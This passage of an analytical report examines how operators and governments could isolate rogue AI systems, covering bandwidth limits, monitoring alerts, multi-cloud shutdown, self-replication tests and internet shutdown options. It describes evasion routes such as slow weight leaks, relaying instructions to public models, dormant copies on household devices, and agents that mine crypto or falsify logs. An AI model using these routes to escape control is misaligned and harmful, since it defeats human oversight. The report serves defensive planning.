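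The assumption most likely to fail is that the transfer starts when the 30 minutes start. If the AI has been sending data for six hours before anyone gets an alert, the operator needs to have kept traffic below about 340 megabits per second, one-thirteenth of the original ceiling.

A ceiling of 4.4 gigabits per second seems workable for a cluster that serves only text. Sending 50 tokens a second to each of a million people would take around 1.6 gigabits per second before overhead (a token is a piece of text about four characters long). Video, transfers of training data between sites, and backups of the model would need far more. Developers save many checkpoints, or intermediate versions of the weights, during training, so a terabyte moving between two of a company's own buildings may look ordinary.

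The same ceiling does little against a slow leak. Stolen weights leaving at 8 megabits per second would add half a percent to the traffic from those million readers. The operator couldn't set a limit low enough to stop this and still serve customers, so it would have to detect the leak. It could, for example, total the data sent to each destination over weeks, since few customers have a reason to receive a terabyte of text.

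### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set a target for how quickly its staff should respond to alarms. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging concerning activity. If a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

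The rule sensibly makes doubt enough for a pause, so nobody has to prove that the danger is real or get an executive's approval. But the two half-hours may run one after the other, and over a full hour, the outbound speed limit needed to keep a terabyte from leaving falls to 2.2 gigabits per second. On an unrestricted 10-gigabit link, the whole file would be gone before the alert was due. A fast response therefore protects the weights only if the site also limits outbound traffic. OpenAI says it has added controls that isolate riskier work from the internet, but it gives no figure for the traffic it allows. The rule also calls for pausing the activity, which may leave the site's connections up.

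OpenAI told Axios, for *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the breach, but perhaps not to stop a theft of weights. The agents reached the internet about three days before the breach, and it is unclear from the statement whether the page would have come before or after that. Copying the weights out at one gigabit per second would have taken two and a quarter hours.

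All of this depends on the monitors detecting an attack. Axios also reports a test in which Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its own monitoring ten times each. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed half of them every time. A 30-minute response doesn't help against an attack that the monitoring misses. OpenAI has since told Axios that it wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, which would make the response faster but wouldn't help detect more attacks.

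### When several clouds host the same model

Containment is harder when a model runs in the developer's cluster and is also available from several cloud companies. Suppose an agent in the developer's cluster starts working against the developer, and technicians unplug every cable ten minutes later. Traffic records show that far less than a terabyte left the building, too little to include the model's weights. If the model existed only in that cluster, this would be strong evidence that the isolation had contained it, but unplugging the cluster does not disconnect the copies that the cloud companies run.

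Because other hosts were available, the agent did not need to take the weights. The software that directs it, plus its notes and instructions, might total 500 kilobytes, which even an 8-megabit-per-second line can transfer in half a second. Once these files are on a small rented server with a paid account at a cloud company that already runs the model, the agent can keep running on that company's copy. In the terms of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the process continues after the technicians stop one of its components.

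The developer must also get the model suspended everywhere else it is hosted, and each host has its own procedure. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys ways of governing models in use, finds that four providers have only partial emergency shutdown mechanisms. Amazon documents the usual steps for retiring a product on its Bedrock service, with notice to customers and help moving to a replacement. OpenAI also gives notice before it retires a model. Anthropic's policy lets it slow, suspend or terminate a customer's access, and Google has specific revocation procedures for certain models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable.

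A retirement notice is too slow to be much use when the agent may be moving its notes to a third provider. Suspending one customer is faster, but only works if someone knows which account belongs to the agent. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal history of emergency stops, contrasts the single button on an escalator with the networked stop that a railway needs. Isolating one cluster is similar to stopping an escalator. Stopping a model that runs on four clouds is more like stopping a railway, because every operator has to act and the agent keeps running until the slowest one does.

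Private licenses make containment even harder. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it and runs it on leased machines, under terms that give the original developer no operational control. The developer could disconnect its own cluster within minutes, but could do nothing about the firm's copy except telephone the firm.

Whether the hosted copies are dangerous depends on what caused the misbehavior. If the cause was specific to one run, such as a task with no legitimate solution, the copies serving customers elsewhere may be harmless, and suspending them would disrupt many businesses for little gain. If training gave the model its unwanted aims, every hosted copy has them too. The developer is unlikely to know which is true on the first day. While investigators work on the isolated cluster, it could ask the hosts to block new accounts and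 disable the tools that let the model act, leaving ordinary question-answering available.

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties with an unreleased model if it keeps the model and its backups in a cluster it can cut off. The developer loses that advantage within hours if it releases the model to cloud companies. To keep some of the advantage, it could write a deadline for suspending the model into each hosting contract and rehearse the suspension with the host before sending the weights.

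## When copies run at many sites and under many accounts

Coverage requires every copy that matters to be inside the cut, which gets harder as a system spreads out. A system can be spread out in three quite different ways, and isolating a few clusters still works in one of them.

| Situation | Where the model runs | What defenders have to find | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many listed sites | Data centers of the developer, its cloud partners and its licensed customers | Nothing, if the records are complete | Isolating every site, or suspending the model there |
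| Unlisted copies | Rented, stolen or personal machines | Every machine | Removing copies faster than they multiply |
| Many accounts | A few clusters | The clusters, or the accounts that reach the model | Isolating those clusters, or closing those accounts |

When a model runs at many listed sites, such as those of the cloud companies that host a released model, the difficulty is mostly coordination, because someone has the list and can call each site. The list must also include each licensee's backups and test machines, and omissions become more likely as the number of licensees grows.

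### Many accounts, few clusters

An agent can act in hundreds of places while the model that directs it runs in one. In September 2026 Reuters reported that thousands of AI agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) describes how volunteers then searched for other such sites. Within about a week they had found at least 12 more, according to *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026).

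Contacting the owner of each website would never have caught up with these agents. But if the agents were OpenAI's, the model presumably ran on clusters that OpenAI owned or rented, and isolating those clusters would have stopped the activity on every website at once.

Closing the right accounts can do the same with less disruption. An agent may use accounts with email services, code hosts and cloud companies to act on the world, and its software also needs an account to send requests to the model. Closing the account that reaches the model stops the agent, rather than taking away one tool as closing an email account would, unless the agent has a key to somebody else's. In that case, the company serving the model can search all its customers' requests for the agent's notes and instructions, if its contracts allow that, but nobody can do this for a copy running on an unknown machine.

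In the Brown University white paper, Colgan and colleagues imagine a more serious case of the same kind, in which a firm adapts a licensed model and runs it on leased machines. Over several weeks, the firm's agent gains access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a complete inventory of its access, and it feeds the firm falsified logs.

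Revoking this agent's credentials one at a time would probably fail. But its model runs on leased machines at one data center, and isolating those machines would cut it off from all of the organizations at once. The organizations would still have to remove whatever the agent had left on their systems. If it had left a program that sends requests to a different model, or a complete copy of a model, the computing would no longer be confined to the leased machines.

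### The rogue replication threat model

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, METR, 2024) describes the danger of unlisted copies. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, Palisade Research, 2026) credits METR with defining autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. In the basic cycle, a copy obtains money or access to a computer and uses it to start another copy, which does the same. No company runs these copies or can switch them off, so defenders have to disable each one.

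The copies need hardware, which costs money unless they steal it. An agent may look for income without being told to. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes an agent that surprised the Alibaba-affiliated team training it by attempting unauthorized cryptocurrency mining. The agent in the Brown scenario extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees.

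How much a copy has to earn depends on the size of the model. Air and colleagues put the rent for one A100, an older Nvidia chip, at $1 to $2 an hour, and for two H100s at $5 to $8. The table applies those prices to two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, which anyone can download, and to a model with a terabyte of weights, about the size of the largest open-weight models.

| Model | Hardware for one copy | Daily rent for one copy | Daily rent for 1,000 copies |
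|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (27 billion weights) | One A100 | $24 to $48 | $24,000 to $48,000 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (122 billion weights) | Two H100s | $120 to $192 | $120,000 to $192,000 |
| A model with one terabyte of weights | About 16 H100s | $960 to $1,540 | $960,000 to $1.5 million |

A thousand copies of the smallest model, running on rented machines, would have to earn between $9 million and $18 million a year to cover the rent. Criminal groups have stolen more than that, but the payments would leave records with every company the copies rented from. Copies on hijacked machines would avoid these bills, though the machines' owners may notice that their expensive chips are suddenly busy.

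### Customer checks by cloud providers

Cloud providers can also refuse to rent out their machines. They can verify a new customer's identity before renting out AI chips, as banks do in know-your-customer checks. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested five frontier models on 86 tasks that a self-replicating agent would need to perform. The models could rent cloud machines but struggled to pass identity checks or to set up agents that would keep running reliably.

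Models improved quickly on these tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. By then the leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, the stage at which identity checks apply, and worse at copying themselves onto machines and keeping access to them. The tasks are simplified, so a model that passes a mock identity check might fail a real one, but it would still be unwise to rely on identity checks alone.

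A check also establishes only who the customer is. The agent in the Brown scenario would pass because it uses the billing relationship of a firm that is a real customer in good standing. An agent that breaks into a server bypasses the check.

Identity checks may be more useful after an incident has begun. A provider that finds one rogue machine can look up what else the same customer has rented, close those accounts, and warn other providers about the customer's name and payment details. One discovery can then lead to others, but only if providers keep the records and have agreed beforehand to share them.

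### Tests of self-replication

Air and colleagues tested whether models could break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there without human help. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0 percent with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4, and the small Qwen3.6-27B also reached 33 percent.

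In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India, in a total of 2 hours and 41 minutes. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that crossing a border was no harder for the agent than moving within a region. A court order against the machine in Finland would not apply to the one in India, and Palisade expects jurisdictional problems to be a nightmare for anyone trying to shut such an agent down.

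In these tests, the Claude and GPT models installed Qwen's weights rather than their own, which were out of reach on their developers' servers. A rogue frontier model would have to get its own weights out, and would then need more and better hardware to run them. So the results are much stronger evidence that small open models can spread than that the most capable closed models can.

In some runs, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face without being told to, instead of copying them across. A misaligned system in a frontier cluster could likewise get around limits on outbound traffic by sending out only its instructions and having a public model carry them out elsewhere, even if no cloud company hosted the system's own model. The resulting agents would be less capable than the original, and a public model might refuse the work or do it badly.

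The test conditions were easy, since each server had a single simple weakness and none of the usual defenses, and the researchers told the agent which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside tests is probably finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips, because few servers on the public internet have them. A low success rate is only partly reassuring. An agent that succeeds 6 percent of the time needs about 17 attempts on average if nobody stops it, although each failure gives somebody a chance to notice.

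Several experts have played down the results. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security expert O'Reilly, who knows of no case of self-replication outside the laboratory involving a locally run language model and points out that malware has copied itself for decades. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions research arguing that autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools matter far more than the ability to make a copy. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of self-replication, found significant obstacles to persistent copies, including models' difficulty in retaining context.

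Persistence is the most important of these objections for isolation, because nobody has to hunt down copies that die out within days. But the *SOCK* results date from September 2025, and the UK institute's results on persistence are about as old. Models have since become much better at breaking into networks, and their ability to keep a program running on someone else's server has probably improved too.

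It is less clear whether models would try to replicate. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. But Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster, so some situations can prompt the behavior. An operator considering isolation already suspects that the system is working against them, so they should worry more about what it can do than about how rarely models have tried to replicate.

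Open models will probably keep gaining this ability. The UK institute estimated in December 2025 that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months. Air and colleagues also note that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer delays releases.

### Swarms on household devices

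Unlisted copies may not need servers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from spreading across devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. In their simplified test, the larger open model GLM-5.2 completed the whole process, as did stronger models. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

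Such copies would be slow. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that a team bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each and ran Google's Gemma4-26B across all of them. The model produced less than half a token per second, so a thousand-word answer would take more than 40 minutes. Each new copy would take a day or more to make.

Even a very large population of copies would have little computing power. The Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million devices, most of them TV boxes. A replicating model that spread as widely would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, less than one standard Nvidia rack.

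Gruetzemacher calls this kind of population an "ARA swarm", from "autonomous replication and adaptation". The term covers modestly to moderately capable agents spread over cloud services, consumer devices and other small machines. Each agent is unsophisticated, but the swarm is hard to eradicate because its agents are widespread, replace their losses and adapt to evade defenders. Gruetzemacher adds that disrupting networks and shutting down computing sites are based on the assumption that the system depends on infrastructure the authorities can control, which may not be true of a swarm.

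Finding these devices would also take powers and tools that governments lack. Barnett and colleagues say that tracking AI chip shipments is technically ready, but that monitoring consumer hardware lacks even a working prototype. Internet providers are better placed to find the devices. Stanciuc reports that providers could notice large files passing between devices that usually have no contact, and then quarantine the customers involved. Such transfers should be easier to spot in homes than in data centers, where Air and colleagues warn that large transfers of model weights are routine.

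Isolation also disrupts a model split across household devices more than one in a cluster, because the cluster's chips stay connected to each other. The 15 boxes have to exchange data for every token, so if they are in different homes and an internet provider disconnects a few, that copy stops computing until other boxes replace them.

### The chance of cutting every site

Suppose a system runs at N sites and defenders try to isolate all of them. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^N.

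| Sites | Chance that every cut succeeds | Expected number of missed sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 10 |

A 90 percent chance of isolating all 1,000 sites would require a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 9,500 at each site. No emergency procedure carried out by a thousand different organizations is likely to be that reliable.

With a 99 percent success rate across 1,000 sites, defenders should expect about ten survivors. If each site holds one copy and the survivors double every week, there will be 640 copies after six weeks, and they will be back to 1,000 before the end of the seventh.

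The 0.99 is optimistic for unlisted copies, because defenders have to find a machine before they can isolate it. If they find 90 percent of the machines and isolate 99 percent of those, about 109 of the 1,000 copies survive and grow back to 1,000 in a little over three weeks. Finding more of the machines would help much more than isolating a larger share of those already found.

Failures are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose the 1,000 copies run at 20 cloud companies, 50 at each, and an order to a company isolates either all 50 or none. If each order succeeds with probability 0.99, the chance that all 20 succeed rises to 82 percent. The expected number of survivors is still ten, but any failure leaves at least 50, which grow back to 1,000 in about four and a half weeks. Concentrating copies at a few companies therefore makes complete success more likely but each failure worse. A fault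 that affects every company, such as a forged message canceling the order, could leave all 1,000 running.

In Air and colleagues' tests, a copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion. But limited hardware helps the defenders, because copies could not double every hour for long. Ten copies would become more than ten million in 20 hours, and at two H100s each they would need roughly all the AI computing power that existed in March 2026, going by Epoch AI's figures. Growth would stop much sooner, when the copies ran out of machines they could break into or afford. If owners fixed the weakness that let the copies in and only 300 vulnerable machines remained, the population could not pass 300 until the copies found another way in.

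Defenders who keep hunting for copies can turn growth into decline. Suppose the copies double each week and defenders then remove 30 percent of them. The population grows by 40 percent a week, and ten survivors need nearly 14 weeks to reach 1,000. If defenders remove 60 percent instead, the population shrinks by a fifth each week, and ten survivors fall to about one after ten weeks. To stop the growth, defenders must remove at least half the copies per doubling time. Zhou and Freeman expect a swarm on household devices to double in days, so defenders would have only days to find half of it.

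Dormant copies can make these figures misleading. Gruetzemacher describes a system that splits its weights among consumer devices and leaves a small program running to monitor the news and restart the system once reports suggest that containment is ending. Searches for busy chips or large transfers would not find the dormant system, and the count of active copies could reach zero while the threat remained.

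Some researchers have proposed using AI to hunt for rogue copies. Gruetzemacher discusses RAND scientist Michael Vermeer's idea of an AI built to find and destroy a rogue one, and observes that the hunting AI would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. That could leave the defenders with a second system to control.

### When isolating most of the copies is enough

The calculation treats every copy as equal, but a system loses far more computing power when it loses a frontier cluster than when it loses a hijacked TV box. Isolating the largest sites can therefore remove most of its computing power even if most copies keep running. Gruetzemacher likewise argues that defenders can disrupt a system without shutting it down completely, though copies would probably keep spreading. Cutting off whole cloud regions or countries would also isolate unlisted machines, but it would do far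 more harm to everyone else.

Losing the large sites hurts a system most if it needs them to become more capable. A botnet the size of Kimwolf would take about 2,500 times as long as the cluster that trained Grok 4 to do the same training, so a three-month run would take more than 600 years, even if home internet connections were fast enough. It could not train its own successor, but it could still send spam, steal passwords or attack websites.

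Partial isolation also slows coordination. Copies that have lost their usual channels must find each other again, and defenders might read any message they send through a public website. This would badly disrupt a plan that needs thousands of agents to act together, but it would hardly affect copies that each break into whatever server is nearest.

Partial isolation is therefore enough when the surviving copies are too weak to do unacceptable harm and defenders can remove more than half of them in each doubling time. A swarm of small open models might be weak enough today. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to harden systems against replicators but also to prepare for a world "where they are here to stay". People already defend against ordinary malware while accepting that it will persist, and O'Reilly's comparison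 supports treating weak replicators the same way.

The same approach would be reckless with a highly capable model. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the UK institute's hardened network at low cost, so a copy of a similar model would not need a large cluster to break into a company. If ten such copies survived out of 1,000, isolation would have removed 99 percent of the computing power, but any one of them could still take over a hospital's network while the search continued.

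## Cutting off cloud regions, countries or the whole internet

When defenders don't know which machines hold copies of the AI, they can isolate a whole area. Cutting off a cloud region, which is a group of data centers that one cloud company runs as a unit, isolates every customer's machines there. Cutting off a country does the same for the machines in its server rooms, offices and homes. Defenders still need to know that all the copies are inside the area.

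It is hard to know whether a cut has isolated every copy of anything that spreads quickly. In Palisade's demonstration, a small model spread across four countries in under three hours. Cutting off any one of those countries afterward would have left copies in the others.

Isolating a larger area also leaves the copies inside it with more to attack. An isolated data center contains mostly the operator's own machines, but copies in an isolated country can still reach its hospitals, banks and power companies. To prevent that, defenders would have to break up the network inside the country as well. In the extreme case, they would shut down the internet everywhere. The shutdown would cover every copy, so containment would depend on whether any links still worked.

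### Three ways to shut down the internet

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines whether the United States could do this alone and at short notice. It assumes an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data center. Besides a shutdown, it considers a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, which Vermeer thinks may not be viable, and AI tools for hunting the rogue system.

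One way to shut down the internet is to withdraw the routes that networks announce to each other through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). These routes show which addresses each network can reach. The internet's backbone belongs to a group of companies called Tier 1 providers, which can reach every other network through free agreements with each other. If all of them withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably based outside the United States, nobody publishes a full list of them, and monitoring systems might automatically reverse such a large change. Vermeer suggests that if the US government could compel only the American providers, it might be able to isolate the United States from the rest of the world.

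A newer, more secure version of BGP offers a quicker way to cut off backbone providers, because it relies on cryptographic certificates that trace back to five regional registries. Whoever controlled those certificates could revoke the providers' credentials, and other networks would then reject their routes, but only if those networks used the secure version. In a small 2022 survey of participants in a routing-security program, just 15 percent had reviewed or tested it.

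The government could instead disable the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. The system depends on 13 root servers, which 12 organizations run using nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of the organizations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer considers this the more feasible option, but most lookups would keep working for about a day because many other servers keep copies of the root records. An AI could also avoid lookups by storing numerical addresses. People rely on names far more than software has to, so disabling DNS might hinder the defenders more than the AI.

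The most robust method is to disconnect the equipment physically. The targets are internet exchange points, more than 1,000 of which connect at least two networks, and undersea cables, which reportedly carry over 99 percent of traffic between continents. As of early 2025, companies had more than 600 cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect everything fast enough to matter. However, a few exchanges in cities such as Frankfurt, London and São Paulo carry a disproportionate share of the traffic. Disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic.

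| Method | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Withdrawing routes | The United States can take control of nearly all Tier 1 providers at once; they can then stop traffic quickly; the AI cannot set up fast routes through smaller or private networks |
| Disabling the name system | The United States can shut down all 13 root servers together; stored copies of their records do not keep lookups working; the AI needs names to find other machines |
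| Disconnecting exchange points and cables | Nearly all governments agree; thousands of people can reach hundreds of sites; traffic cannot move to satellites, private cables and direct links between companies |

Vermeer most doubts the assumptions about the AI. A capable system might build its own routes through machines it controls, and it could easily do without domain names. Private links are a problem for the physical method because large internet companies, some of which also run large AI clusters, have built their own fiber networks and undersea cables that bypass the public exchanges.

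A partial shutdown would make it harder to move large files but would barely affect short messages. If it slowed a connection between two continents from 1 gigabit per second to 10 megabits per second, sending a terabyte of model weights would take more than nine days instead of about two hours. An agent's software and instructions would still arrive in under a second. A partial shutdown could therefore keep a large model from reaching new sites, but existing copies could still coordinate.

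Vermeer concludes that even if all the assumptions held, a shutdown would contain the AI but not eradicate it. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organize that work without the internet.

### How fast and how widely a quarantine has to act

Engineers have faced a similar problem with computer worms, programs that copy themselves between machines without human help. In July 2001, a worm called Code Red infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours through a known flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Two years later, *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, simulated how quickly and widely networks would have had to filter traffic to stop the worm.

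Their model borrows an equation from the study of infectious disease:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the fraction of vulnerable machines already infected, and β is the rate at which each infected machine reaches vulnerable ones. Code Red tried random addresses, and the simulation assumes each copy made 10 attempts a second. About 360,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so an infected machine found a vulnerable one about every 20 minutes.

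Moore and colleagues used this model to compare two defenses. In the first, every network blocks all traffic from any machine known to be infected. This kept infections to 1 percent of vulnerable machines over 24 hours, but only if the networks reacted within 20 minutes. If they reacted more slowly, a typical infected machine passed the worm on before they blocked it. In the second, networks block any message that contains the worm's code, whichever machine sends it. One sample of the code is enough to stop every copy, so the networks had about two hours to react. A worm that tried addresses 100 times as fast as Code Red would have cut that to about two minutes.

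These results assume that every network takes part. The researchers also tested the second defense on a map of more than 11,000 real networks, with a two-hour reaction time. Code Red still infected over a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day when three-quarters of customer networks filtered their own traffic, but less than 5 percent when only the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered everything that crossed their networks. This supports Vermeer's focus on backbone companies and major exchanges.

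Even small gaps in the filtering mattered a great deal. Filtering by the top 100 providers covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks, but a worm ten times as fast as Code Red still infected at least 18 percent of vulnerable machines, no matter how quickly the filtering began. An internet shutdown that missed a few private links could fail in the same way if the AI could spread quickly enough over them.

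### The 1988 worm and the missing fix

Real quarantines have also kept defenders from communicating. On the evening of November 2, 1988, a Cornell student's program, now called the Morris worm, began spreading across the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. It infected up to 6,000 of them within hours, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The worm destroyed no data, but it ran so many copies of itself that some machines stopped working.

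The worm could enter a machine through a flaw in the mail software, so many sites shut off their mail. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) calls this a serious mistake, because the worm had other ways in and the defenders were using mail to share the fix. Closing major mail relays delayed some critical messages by as much as 20 hours. The worm was safe on machines that were already infected when they lost contact, because their operators could not learn how to remove it.

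One of the delayed messages gave brief instructions for stopping the worm. Andy Sudduth, a friend of the worm's author, posted it anonymously in the early hours of November 3. Donn Seeley's chronology, *A Tour of the Worm*, records that the message got stuck at a gateway that its operators had shut down to fight the worm. It arrived almost two days later, after experts had removed the worm from most sites.

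The US military disconnected its network in a more orderly way. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that the Defense Communications Agency closed the mail bridges between Milnet, the military network, and Arpanet, the research network, at 11:30 on the morning of November 3. It reopened them at 11:00 the next day. Both networks kept running internally, and people could still use the telephone. An MIT researcher who had worked out one of the worm's attacks phoned the details to Berkeley, where a team was writing the fixes.

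Disconnecting early presumably saved some machines from infection, but some sites were still offline more than three weeks later because their operators did not trust their own systems. Network monitors recorded attacks by surviving copies of the worm until early December. Spafford credits the quick recovery to the open network, which let specialists around the country exchange code and findings. But the fixes had traveled over the same network as the worm, so officials who met to review the incident called for an emergency broadcast network in their *Recommendations from the 8 November 1988 Post Mortem of the Virus Propagation*.

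Defenders today would lose more in a shutdown. Many of their security tools, including the AI models they might use to search for intrusions, run in distant data centers. They would need to store the tools, instructions and contact details on site before an emergency.

### How an AI differs from a worm

A large model is in some ways easier to quarantine than a worm. Code Red was small and could run on hundreds of thousands of ordinary web servers. A large model takes far longer to send and can't run on most of those servers. A quarantine that takes hours to impose might therefore still be useful against a large model, although it would have been too late against a fast worm. Small models are closer to worms in this respect. Copies in Air and colleagues' tests took 30 to 60 minutes to make, not much longer than Code Red took to find a new server to infect.

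In other ways, the comparison is too optimistic. The more effective defense in the simulations depends on recognizing the worm's code. If a worm kept rewriting itself, Moore and colleagues point out, defenders could be forced back to blocking machines one at a time, which leaves much less time to react. An AI could rewrite its software for each new machine and encrypt its messages. It could also choose its targets carefully, whereas Code Red revealed itself by trying addresses at random.

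The two also differ in what happens after the quarantine. Code Red and the Morris worm could not invent new attacks, so a machine with the right software fixes was safe from them. Moore and colleagues judged their defenses over 24 hours because they thought specialists would need at least that long to develop a treatment. An AI that lost one way into a machine could look for another, and could wait for the quarantine to end. The worms are therefore better evidence about how gaps and lost communication undermine a quarantine than about how long an AI would need to be quarantined.

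### What a wide cut costs

A wide cut mostly disconnects systems that have nothing to do with the AI. Vermeer lists finance, public safety, traffic control, military functions and the control systems of critical infrastructure among the activities that depend on the internet. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for several days, even in one region, could cause severe supply shortages, because companies use it to coordinate deliveries.

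Cutting off a single cloud region could also affect people far away. Loudoun County, Virginia, has many data centers and several internet exchanges, and a 2016 estimate put its share of all internet traffic at 50 to 70 percent. That figure is old and was probably too high even then, but disconnecting the county would still interrupt services well beyond Virginia. The 1988 cut between the military and research networks was much simpler, since one agency could close the bridges and each side could work without the other. Today, the links across a national border include undersea cables, satellites and private lines, and they have many owners.

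Gruetzemacher proposes that governments take wide measures once the damage from an incident is about as large as the damage the measures would cause. This rule sensibly keeps the response in proportion, but it needs two changes. Officials should count the damage they expect, because if they count only damage that has already happened, they will wait while the copies spread. They should also allow for the chance that the cut fails. If a national shutdown has a one-in-five chance of preventing the expected damage, that damage has to be at least five times as large as the damage from the shutdown to justify it.

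The cost also makes a wide cut hard to maintain. A company might keep one data center offline for weeks, but a country could hardly do without the internet for that long. The pressure to reconnect would be greatest in the first few days, long before anyone could search every machine for dormant copies. A short shutdown could still be useful if it gave defenders time to finish a specific task, such as fixing the flaw that let the copies spread. Otherwise, it would delay the spread by a few days at enormous expense.

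### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND used a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency to test how officials might approach this decision (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 participants were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

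In the exercise's opening scenario, a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and participants did not know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

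In the first half, the participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or preempt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The government could hardly prepare for a conflict with China while asking for its help, so participants in every run wanted a faster way to identify the attacker.

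This matters especially for a wide cut, because a global shutdown needs foreign governments and companies to cooperate. If the United States spent the first week blaming China, it would probably get much less help in the second week. A unilateral shutdown could also look like the start of an attack, since affected countries would lose their connections without knowing why. Participants in all four runs wanted a back channel to China to be set up in advance for discussing a rogue AI.

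Participants called some measures "no-regret" options because they made sense whoever was responsible. These included isolating data centers that might be compromised, strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The label is slightly too strong, since isolating the wrong data center does some harm, though little compared with shutting down a country's internet. In the second half, participants looked for ways to attack the agents themselves, with ideas ranging from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then because the agents had spread so far.

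The exercise is better evidence of what decision-makers would want than of what would work. Smith and colleagues wrote the scenario so that the agents had already spread worldwide by the second half, which ruled out containing them at a few sites. Nobody had to carry out a shutdown or deal with its effects. Still, the participants' requests point to practical gaps. In all four runs, they questioned whether the government could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale. They also wanted to unplug the most vulnerable infrastructure before the attackers reached it, but they had no list of what to unplug and had to start from the government's broad categories of critical industries.

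Disconnecting likely targets avoids much of the coverage problem, because officials can find a water plant even when they can't find the AI. It also leaves the rest of the internet running. Staff would have to be able to run the plant by hand, and they would need another way to receive warnings and software fixes, as the isolated sites did in 1988. Disconnecting a plant would do little good if the agents were already in its systems, so staff would have to check those systems before relying on them.

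## What an isolated cluster can still do

Even if every copy of the system is inside the isolated cluster and has no path out, the system is still running on thousands of chips. Isolation then contains it only if people can tolerate what it does inside the cluster (the tolerable remainder) and the isolation lasts until they have removed it (duration). These conditions conflict because a careful search for hidden copies takes weeks, and the system can keep acting during that time.

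### Why the machines keep working

A cluster needs little from outside to compute, because the chips stay linked to each other and the weights and training data are usually stored in the same building. If technicians unplug the outside network lines halfway through a training run, the run will probably continue.

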